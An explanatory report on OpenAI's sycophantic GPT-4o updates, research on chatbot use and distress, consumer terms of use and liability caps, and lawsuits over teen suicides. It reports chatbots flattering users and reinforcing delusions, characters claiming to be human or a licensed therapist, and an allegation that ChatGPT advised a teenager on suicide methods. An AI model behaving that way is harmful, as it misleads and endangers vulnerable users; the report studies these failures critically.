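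The version OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw HH within days because its flattery was so obvious, but people used GG, whose flattery was milder, for much longer. If flattery harmed people that spring and summer, most of the harm probably came from versions that stayed in use.

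### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. A few days later it also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more influence, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

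That July, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the changes. The company had published only summaries and had not arranged independent checks.

There is now good evidence that OpenAI kept some of these promises. Users can choose between personalities. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5, the default from August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In October the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). For that work, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI organised the comparison, and pairs of experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers,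 but the Stanford psychiatrists who had tested both models also found GPT-5 better.

It is harder to check whether behaviour problems can now block a launch, since a cancelled launch may leave no public trace. It is also unclear how far OpenAI has reduced its reliance on users' immediate reactions. The company says it adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. But in a December 2025 memo, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Low, Altman made this the top priority and wrote that OpenAI should lead rankings such as LM Arena. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The memo shows that OpenAI still wanted to make more use of these signals, though it may have learned to do so more safely.

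OpenAI also checks whether users like its safety features. It later added short safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, which made the feature easy to adopt. It would be more informative to know what the company does when users prefer the less safe answer.

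### What the evidence on distress can prove

A study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT provides causal evidence on some questions, but not on the one that drew the most attention. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

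Participants whose chatbot had an engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. After adjustment for time spent, they were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it. So a feature that increases use doesn't necessarily make people worse off, at least when they use it briefly.

The heaviest users fared worst, but this is only a correlation because participants chose how long to talk. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

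Its participants also used ChatGPT far less than the people in the most troubling cases. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. VentureBeat describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, who spent 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day, in conversations that convinced him he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional language in more than three million conversations. Most sampled users treated ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges. The joint summary, MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, warns that effects on such a group may not show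 up in platform-wide averages.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. The exact definitions, from OpenAI, cover people active in a given week:

| Share of weekly users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|
| 0.07% | Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania |
| 0.15% | Conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent |
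| 0.15% | Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |

Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, each of the 0.15% shares amounts to 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI warned that its methods produce false positives and that the estimates could change considerably. More people could be affected over a year than in any one week, since different people may be in distress at different times.

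These figures don't show what caused the distress, and people in crisis may turn to ChatGPT because it is always available. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions or none. The Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can show how a chatbot encouraged someone step by step, but not how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

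The best causal evidence here is the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found a small drop in social satisfaction. It doesn't show that sycophancy causes psychosis. The evidence still justifies testing for that danger before release, because such tests are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Users demand GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. VentureBeat reported that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within about a day. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake but also warned that chatbots could reinforce delusions in a small percentage of users.

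Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up safety to gain users. The company improved its handling of mental health conversations the same month, and a company can also attract users by making answers faster or more accurate.

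In November 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. OpenAI (2026) later said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Complaints from a relatively small group therefore influenced the default model for everyone.

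On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said publicly that nearly everyone had moved to newer models, and that these now had the warmth and creativity GPT-4o's users wanted. According to people briefed on the decision and quoted by To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

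Although only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that they numbered about 100,000, and the Journal thought there could be several hundred thousand. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the model's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Some users tried to rebuild the model with OpenAI's API, where it remained available.

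These users knew how much the model had helped them, which the safety tests could not measure. OpenAI could not dismiss that just because the model also had risks. But most of the people who wanted it back felt it had done them good, and someone in the middle of a delusion might feel the same. People whom the model had badly harmed were less likely to campaign for its return.

Offering GPT-4o only to adults who asked for it exposed far fewer people to it than keeping it as the default would have. But the people most likely to choose it included those most attached to it.

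### Returning users as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is a reasonable measure, because people soon abandon a tool that gives them bad answers, and someone who returns every day to study or write code is probably getting something from it. Behavior can also be more informative than survey answers. A company that ignored its users' habits might build a safer product that hardly anyone used, and people might turn to a less careful competitor instead.

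A company can't tell from return rates whether a user has formed a useful habit or become dependent. A student who comes back every evening because the explanations are good counts the same as a lonely person who comes back because nobody else seems to understand them. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI promised, may not solve this. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, while their satisfaction with other people was lower than in the neutral group. To tell the difference, a company would also have to ask how users' lives were going outside the app.

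The pressure to grow continued in 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Techmeme's *Sources* (2026), OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and its weekly user target. Its board and chief financial officer questioned the company's huge spending on data centres as growth slowed.

Advertising may add to that pressure. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that Altman had delayed advertising plans in December 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, but advertisements now help pay for the free version. A subscriber pays the same for ten hours of use as for one, even though the extra use takes more computing power, while a free user who sees advertisements may bring in more money by staying longer. That gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations, though it doesn't show that the company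 designs ChatGPT to do so.

Researchers know less about teenagers. About 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for personal support, according to figures that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, but the two OpenAI and MIT studies excluded people who said they were under 18. By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced software that tries to predict whether a user is a minor in most markets. The company linked this to its plans for a version of ChatGPT that would give adults more freedom. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teenager could get the less restricted version.

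## What do terms of use and warnings ask users to accept, and do users take them in?

Outside Europe, a chatbot's terms of use leave users with most of the risk of relying on its output, whichever version the company releases. European consumers usually get better terms for the same products, because consumer law there restricts what companies can put in a contract.

### What users agree to

Consumer AI products generally come "as is", which means users take them with whatever faults they have. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT will be accurate or suit any particular purpose. Users accept that they rely on its answers at their "sole risk". They also agree to check each answer before using it and not to substitute it for professional advice.

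Google (2026) supplies its services in the United States on the same basis and tells users not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. Microsoft (2025) went further in its October 2025 terms, describing its chatbot Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". In the same terms, Microsoft called Copilot "your personal AI companion" and set rules for using it to shop and carry out tasks. After users noticed the entertainment wording, Microsoft confirmed that the phrase needed updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

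Users also take responsibility for what the chatbot writes. OpenAI counts both the user's questions and ChatGPT's answers as "Content", and makes the user responsible for ensuring that neither breaks the law. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make people who use its agent features responsible for what the agent does, including what it buys. They must set suitable limits and review the agent's actions, which is hard for someone who uses an agent to avoid supervising the task.

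Users can recover very little for a loss under these contracts. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who subscribes for $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, and a free user $100, however large the loss. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only the previous six months, so a subscriber paying the same price could recover at most $120. Anthropic excludes damages of every kind, including those it could have foreseen, and applies the cap to any liability the law does not let it exclude.

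An indemnity makes the user pay when someone else brings a claim against the company. If Copilot invents a criminal record for a builder, a user posts it online, and the builder sues Microsoft, the Copilot terms require the user to cover Microsoft's losses and lawyers' fees. Anthropic's terms outside Europe contain a similar clause covering claims from almost any use of Claude. OpenAI and Google require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

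The terms also determine where users can bring a claim. OpenAI requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, and bars users from joining class actions. Users can opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still go to a small claims court. Arbitration may be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but the ban on class actions matters when a fault harms many people slightly. If a fault costs ten million users $30 each, the total loss is $300 million, but hardly anyone will start a case over $30. OpenAI allows an arbitrator to hear up to 50 similar claims together if at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file them, but 50 claims of $30 would total only $1,500.

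Finally, users agree that the product and its terms may change. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that would seriously disadvantage users, while other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Anthropic reserves the right to modify its services at any time without notice. A duty to announce harmful changes might not help much. OpenAI thought its sycophantic update of April 2025 was an improvement, so it probably would not have warned anyone.

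### How the European versions differ

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. In them, OpenAI commits to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Under this wording, OpenAI would struggle to call a risk unforeseeable if a system card had already described it. The cap of $100 or a year's fees applies only to business use.

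Google's terms for Belgium replace the "as is" clause with a legal guarantee, which makes Google liable if a service doesn't work as it should. That standard depends partly on the service's usual purposes and on how the seller describes it, so Google's advertising can affect what it owes its customers.

Anthropic changed less in the European version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). It keeps both the "as is" clause and a cap on its liability, but acknowledges users' legal rights and does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It also drops the general indemnity, though users whose accounts it closes for a serious breach may have to cover its losses.

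| Company | Where the terms apply | Most a consumer can recover | Consumer indemnity | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100 | No | Arbitration, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI | EEA, Switzerland, UK | No fixed cap | No | Local courts |
| Anthropic | Outside Europe | 6 months' fees or $100 | Yes | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic | EEA, Switzerland | 6 months' fees or €100, with no limit for death or injury caused by negligence | No | Irish or local courts |
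| Google | United States | 12 months' fees or $200 | No | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Google | Belgium | No fixed cap | No | Local courts |

Where the table gives two amounts, the larger one applies. All the American caps apply only as far as the law allows, and courts may refuse to enforce some of them.

### Duties that users cannot fulfil

Even the European terms give consumers duties they have no practical way to carry out. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms that an EU consumer had to accept for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They saved copies of 21 documents in November 2025 and drew up 59 questions about the service, its inputs and outputs, and the legal arrangements. For each service, a different pair from a group of four people answered the questions separately and then compared answers.

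The pairs had to resolve 86 differences, or about one for every four questions. In most, only one reader had recorded the information, and in the rest, the two had recorded different things. One of the four readers, who had experience with legal terms, went back to the documents with each pair to settle the differences. These readers had a list of questions and examples of what to look for, so an ordinary user would probably miss more.

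Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers clearly described the features users would get. None promised a particular level of performance, stability or accuracy, and all could change the service without notice. These terms applied to paying and free users alike. All six made users solely responsible for ensuring that their inputs and outputs followed the rules. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no provider made clear which violations would lead to suspension and which to permanent closure.

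Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draw a dragon for a school poster, and the result closely copies an artist's work from the training data. The user is responsible for the copy, even though the company chose the data, trained the model and added hidden instructions to the request. The user has never seen the artist's work, can't search the training data for it, and can only change the request to try to get a different picture. Most of the providers also prohibited reverse engineering, so a user who tried to find out how the model produced the picture could break the terms.

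All six providers used automatic filters to detect forbidden material, but none explained how the filters worked. Someone writing a crime novel may not know which scene will trigger a filter until the provider suspends their account. Four providers offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or close accounts.

OpenAI takes on more of this risk for business customers. Under its *Service terms*, it protects companies that use its API or ChatGPT Enterprise against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, except in some cases, such as when the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features or should have known that the output was infringing. Its consumer terms include no such protection. OpenAI can evidently bear at least some of the risk of copied material when it has a commercial reason to.

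Pandit and colleagues also found some unusual clauses. DeepSeek applied only Chinese law, wherever the user lived. Mistral prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to the authorities unless AI law required it, and didn't make clear whether this covered individual consumers. Anthropic let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but could still use any conversation they rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so Claude users had to give up some privacy to report a bad answer about a private problem.

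The study's yes-or-no tables make the contracts look more alike than they are. The researchers recorded that no provider accepted liability for outputs, but in its European terms OpenAI accepts responsibility for some foreseeable losses. They also reported an "as is" clause for every provider except Google. OpenAI's main European terms don't contain that phrase, so its entry may come from its separate service terms, which apply the phrase to beta features. These details don't change the central finding that users are responsible for outputs they can influence but not control.

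Pandit and colleagues recommend that companies write separate terms for consumers, describe what they are selling and state how much control users have over the outputs. Clearer terms would help people decide whether to use a product, but a user who understood a duty still couldn't meet it if that required checking the training data. For that problem, the researchers suggest that new rules may be needed to limit how much liability a company can pass to people who cannot control its service.

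### Do people read the terms and act on warnings?

Google begins its terms by saying that they are "tempting to skip". Earlier research cited by Pandit and colleagues found that people generally don't read such contracts, which are long and hard to understand. The terms are sometimes hard to find, too. When Pandit and colleagues followed the link to Copilot's terms on several devices and browsers, they landed on a marketing page each time.

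Terms of use differ between products, so users who read them have to do so again for each new product. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Anthropic had the most detailed rules. OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13, while most of the others set the minimum at 18. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek specifically prohibited using their services for medical, legal or other professional advice without a suitable professional. Only xAI had no specific rule against content that encourages suicide, self-harm or bullying.

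A rule in the terms may also have little effect on what people do. xAI prohibited users from violating people's privacy or endangering children. Yet people used its chatbot, Grok, to make at least 20,000 sexualised images in less than three weeks from 25 December 2025, according to a count that Davidson and colleagues cite.

Users can learn that chatbots make mistakes from the on-screen notice or from experience, without reading the terms of use. Knowing which answers to doubt is harder, and a notice that appears under every answer doesn't help with that.

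Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user who sees no warning follows them all. If a general notice makes the user cautious enough to ignore 20 answers at random, they avoid two wrong answers on average but also lose 18 good ones. If the company instead attaches a warning to the 20 answers most likely to be wrong, and these include eight of the 10 mistakes, a user who ignores those 20 avoids eight wrong answers and loses only 12 good ones.

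If people rely less on a chatbot after seeing a notice, that doesn't prove the notice helps. To find out, researchers would have to show the notice to only some people, give everyone a mixture of right and wrong answers, and see whether the notice made people reject more of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues studied contracts rather than users' behaviour, so their work can't show whether notices help, but it does show that companies rely heavily on users to check answers.

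A company could use its own test results to decide where a warning is needed, such as on subjects its model often gets wrong or in long conversations, where OpenAI's safeguards can weaken. A message that appeared after several hours of intense conversation, advising the user to take a break and talk to someone they trust, would be more informative than permanent small print. It might not persuade someone already deep in a delusion, who would probably be helped more by a better-trained model than by any warning.

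### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. In the announcement, which Davidson and colleagues quote, the company called health one of the most common uses of ChatGPT and estimated that more than 230 million people asked it about health and wellness every week. But OpenAI's terms stated that its services were "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The researchers found this clause in November 2025 and considered it somewhat at odds with the new product. It was still in the *Service terms* that OpenAI updated on 13 November 2026.

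The clause and the announcement don't strictly contradict each other, because people can ask ChatGPT to explain a blood test or help them prepare for an appointment without asking for a diagnosis. But in practice, it is hard to keep this kind of help separate from diagnosis. Someone may ask at night whether a chest pain can wait until morning, and go back to bed if ChatGPT's answer is reassuring. OpenAI can foresee such questions, since it knows how often people ask about health.

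Under OpenAI's general terms, users must not use an output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including medical ones. Read literally, this rule would bar the person with the chest pain from acting on the answer. If the answer was wrong and led to a serious injury, a free user outside Europe could recover at most $100 under the contract, unless the law overrode the cap. A European user could argue that the loss was foreseeable.

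Hospitals and clinics that use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product, have duties that suit them better. OpenAI requires them to verify the information and use independent professional judgement, and forbids them to use the product to analyse medical images or heart traces. A doctor knows how to check a suggested diagnosis, but a patient at home usually doesn't, and may be using ChatGPT because no doctor is available. Anthropic also requires human oversight when people use Claude in healthcare, according to Davidson and colleagues. In January 2026 it announced Claude for Healthcare, a product for the healthcare industry.

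None of this shows whether ChatGPT Health gives good advice. The Stanford psychiatrists' finding that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o doesn't show it either, since a model can be better than its predecessor without being safe enough for this use. A useful test would present ChatGPT Health with realistic symptoms and compare its advice with doctors' judgement. It would count emergencies the chatbot played down separately from harmless complaints for which it recommended hospital, because the first kind of mistake can kill someone while the second usually wastes time and money.

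As with signs of distress, a low rate can still mean a lot of people. Using invented percentages, if 1% of the 230 million people had an emergency in a given week and ChatGPT wrongly reassured 1% of those, it would mislead 23,000 people. Some of them would otherwise have had no advice, or worse advice from a website.

### The case for limiting liability

Companies have a reasonable argument for some of these terms. A kettle's maker can test its few obvious uses, but a chatbot's users may ask for anything from a wedding speech to help with rewiring a house. The company doesn't know whether users will follow the chatbot's instructions, or whether they have left out a detail that makes those instructions dangerous. If it had to pay for every loss, it might make the chatbot refuse useful questions or charge everyone more to cover a few risky uses.

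Unlimited liability could also end free access. Anthropic states that it would not offer its services on the same terms without the limits on its liability. The strength of this argument depends on how often a company would have to pay. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and each person it harms receives $100,000. If it harms one user in a million each year, the bill is $100 million, or 10 cents per user, which a company could probably cover from advertising. If it harms one in 10,000, the bill is $10 billion, or $10 per user, which might be more than a free user brings in. But the company would also have good reason to fix a product that did that much harm.

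The European terms are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. OpenAI and Google serve European consumers without a fixed cap on their liability, and Anthropic serves them without limiting its liability for negligent injury. None of the three has had to leave the market because of the cost. This suggests that they can offer a mass-market chatbot while accepting more responsibility than they do under their American terms. It doesn't prove that they could afford to drop their caps in the United States, where lawsuits are often more expensive and juries can award larger sums.

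Competition probably won't improve the terms by itself. A user who dislikes OpenAI's terms will find much the same ones at Google or Anthropic, and few people compare liability clauses when choosing a chatbot. Companies therefore have little to gain by offering better terms, except to business customers who read the contract and can insist on changes.

The argument for limiting liability is strongest for losses that depend on the user's own plans, such as profits that a business loses by relying on a chatbot's forecast, because the user knows how much money is at stake and can seek a second opinion. The argument is much weaker for physical injuries from a use that the company advertises, because the company can foresee that use and test for it. For example, when OpenAI launches a product called ChatGPT Health, it knows that people will ask about their health, even though it may not be able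 to anticipate everything they will do with ChatGPT.

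## Can a company disclaim responsibility for harm to its users?

A company's terms can often limit what it owes users for lost money, but they can rarely protect it from paying for an injury it caused. However, an arbitration clause or a $100 cap on damages may discourage an injured person from suing even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

Suppose a man with chest pain goes back to bed because ChatGPT reassured him, and a heart attack leaves him unable to work. He sues OpenAI in the United States, and the company invokes the $100 cap on liability in its terms. The cap protects OpenAI only if he agreed to the terms, the law allows such a cap, and his claim is one that a contract can limit. If any of these conditions fails, he can seek full compensation, but he must still prove that OpenAI was legally at fault and that ChatGPT's answer led to his injury.

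### Did the user agree to the terms?

American courts generally hold people to terms they never read, as long as the company displayed the terms clearly and the person clearly signalled agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to hold visitors to the terms of a website that had put its notice in tiny grey print. An adult who creates a chatbot account by clicking a button beside a clear notice has probably agreed to the terms. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in has a better argument that they never agreed.

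In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract, even after using the product for months. The contract stands until the minor cancels it, however, and the two sides may first dispute who decides whether it binds them. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an arbitrator should decide whether a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 was released from the terms because of her age. A child may therefore have to challenge the terms, including the arbitration clause, in arbitration.

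Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In September 2025, a Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee that her autistic son became paranoid and harmed himself after he began using it, and later needed psychiatric hospital care (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F*). When she sued, the company argued that a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15 required arbitration and capped its liability at $100. She testified that the company threatened years of appeals if the family didn't agree to arbitrate, and then refused to take part in the arbitration.

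This is one side's account, but the threat she described was realistic. If a federal judge refuses a company's request to send a case to arbitration, the company can appeal immediately. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), the judge must halt the case until the appeal is over. That delay may matter more than the cap to a family with a child in hospital.

Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge in the same Texas court later let one minor's claims against the app's maker, Character Technologies, resume. The plaintiff had reported that an arbitrator found the claims fell outside the arbitration clause. The minor is probably A.F.'s son, in which case the clause delayed the family's case but didn't end it.

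### Does the law allow the clause?

Nearly every American state has adopted the part of the Uniform Commercial Code that governs sales of goods. New York's version, given in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets a seller limit consequential damages, meaning compensation for losses that follow from a fault, unless the limit is "unconscionable", or grossly unfair. If consumer goods injure someone, a limit on these damages is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court will treat it as unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. This presumption does not apply to commercial losses. Another section lets sellers use the words "as is" to avoid implied promises about quality.

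This may not help the man with the chest pain, because a chatbot that runs on a company's servers may not count as "goods", and a free user hasn't bought anything. A court could apply the rule by analogy or rely on the general principle that it need not enforce an unconscionable contract, but he would have more to argue in either case.

California law governs OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court ruled that this also prevents a company from capping damages for wilful injury. California courts also won't enforce agreements that release a company in advance from liability for gross negligence. But a company has much more freedom to limit what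 it pays when its ordinary carelessness causes only financial loss.

British law is simpler for an injured consumer. Under section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Agreeing to such a term or knowing about it doesn't by itself mean that a person has accepted the risk. A British user in the same position would still have to prove negligence, but not that a $100 cap was unfair.

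For other losses, section 62 of the Act makes an unfair term unenforceable against the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a "significant imbalance" between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A business that supplies a service must also use reasonable care and skill, and can't contract out of that duty. It can cap its liability for breaching this duty, but the cap must be fair and no lower than the price the consumer paid.

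The European Union's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)* uses much the same fairness test for terms that the consumer did not negotiate. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury and clauses that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration. The list is only a guide, so national courts must judge each term. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually stays in force. EU countries must also provide penalties, but may limit them to terms that national law bans outright or that a business keeps using after a final ruling against the term. A company may therefore risk little by including a doubtful clause until someone challenges it.

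### Claims that do not depend on a contract

An injured user can often sue without relying on the contract. They can bring a negligence claim, based on the general duty to take reasonable care, or a product liability claim, based on a defect such as an unsafe design. In some product liability cases, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises the American rules. A restatement is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under section 18, disclaimers and limits on remedies "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products liability claims" for injuries from new products, because most consumers lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves. The section leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could give up some rights in exchange for something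 worthwhile, but people who click "agree" to use a free chatbot have little of either.

Brothers and Lau, in *Florida court declines to find exculpatory clauses preclude strict products liability claims*, describe how a Florida court applied the same principle. The court cited decisions from Colorado, Illinois, California, Indiana and Kansas, and from two federal appeals courts, so the principle has wide support.

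The rule doesn't help someone who has lost only money. American courts usually limit that person to a contract claim, where the "as is" clause and the cap apply. The cap is a serious obstacle if ChatGPT's bad tax advice costs a user $5,000 in penalties, but section 18 should remove it if a defect in the product causes a heart attack.

The rule also covers only products. Section 19 defines these as tangible goods and other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way, and it excludes services. Courts have generally refused to hold publishers strictly liable for wrong information in books, partly to protect free speech. AI companies can therefore argue that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers resemble a book's contents. If they succeed, an injured user can still sue for negligence. But the company's terms would then matter more, because some states let businesses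 use signed releases to block ordinary negligence claims.

Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* prevents companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability under the directive. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Companies can be liable for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

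The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the claimant presents a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. These rules could matter a great deal for chatbots, because the company has the test results.

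Each EU country has to put the directive into its national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but an injured person can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The new rules don't apply to products already on the market by that date, so a model launched in 2025 would come under the old rules, though a substantial update might make it a new product.

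It also remains unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In the 2021 *Krone* case, decided under the 1985 rules, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a wrong answer about chest pain likewise does not make its chatbot defective. The claimant could reply that the fault lies in software that reassures people when it should send them to hospital. The claimant's argument seems better to me, since a chatbot's answers result from its design, but no court has to accept it.

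### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was an early test of whether American product law covers chatbots. The court was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, a stage at which the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

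Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within months. Many of its characters insisted they were real people, and one presented itself as a licensed therapist. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. The defendants relied mainly on free speech and the argument that the app was not a product, rather than on the terms of use.

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this distinction, a missing age check is a matter of design, while a fictional queen's opinions are expression. Some features, such as a character's claim to be human, are harder to classify, because the claim is made in words but the company can design its characters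 not to make it.

MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims proceed. She also let Garcia pursue Google for assisting Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had refused, on safety grounds, to release a chatbot that Character Technologies' founders built while working there. The judge considered this enough to suggest that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that she could not yet consider evidence of corrective steps taken after 2021.

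The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and other courts don't have to follow Judge Conway's reasoning. But the case shows that a chatbot company can face a costly lawsuit over an injury despite its terms.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their allegations that ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. The parents also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and designed the chatbot to encourage dependence.

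OpenAI replied that the boy, Adam, had died because he misused ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibit use for self-harm and forbid users to bypass safeguards. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". According to OpenAI, the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had thought about suicide long before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work. No court has found either account to be true.

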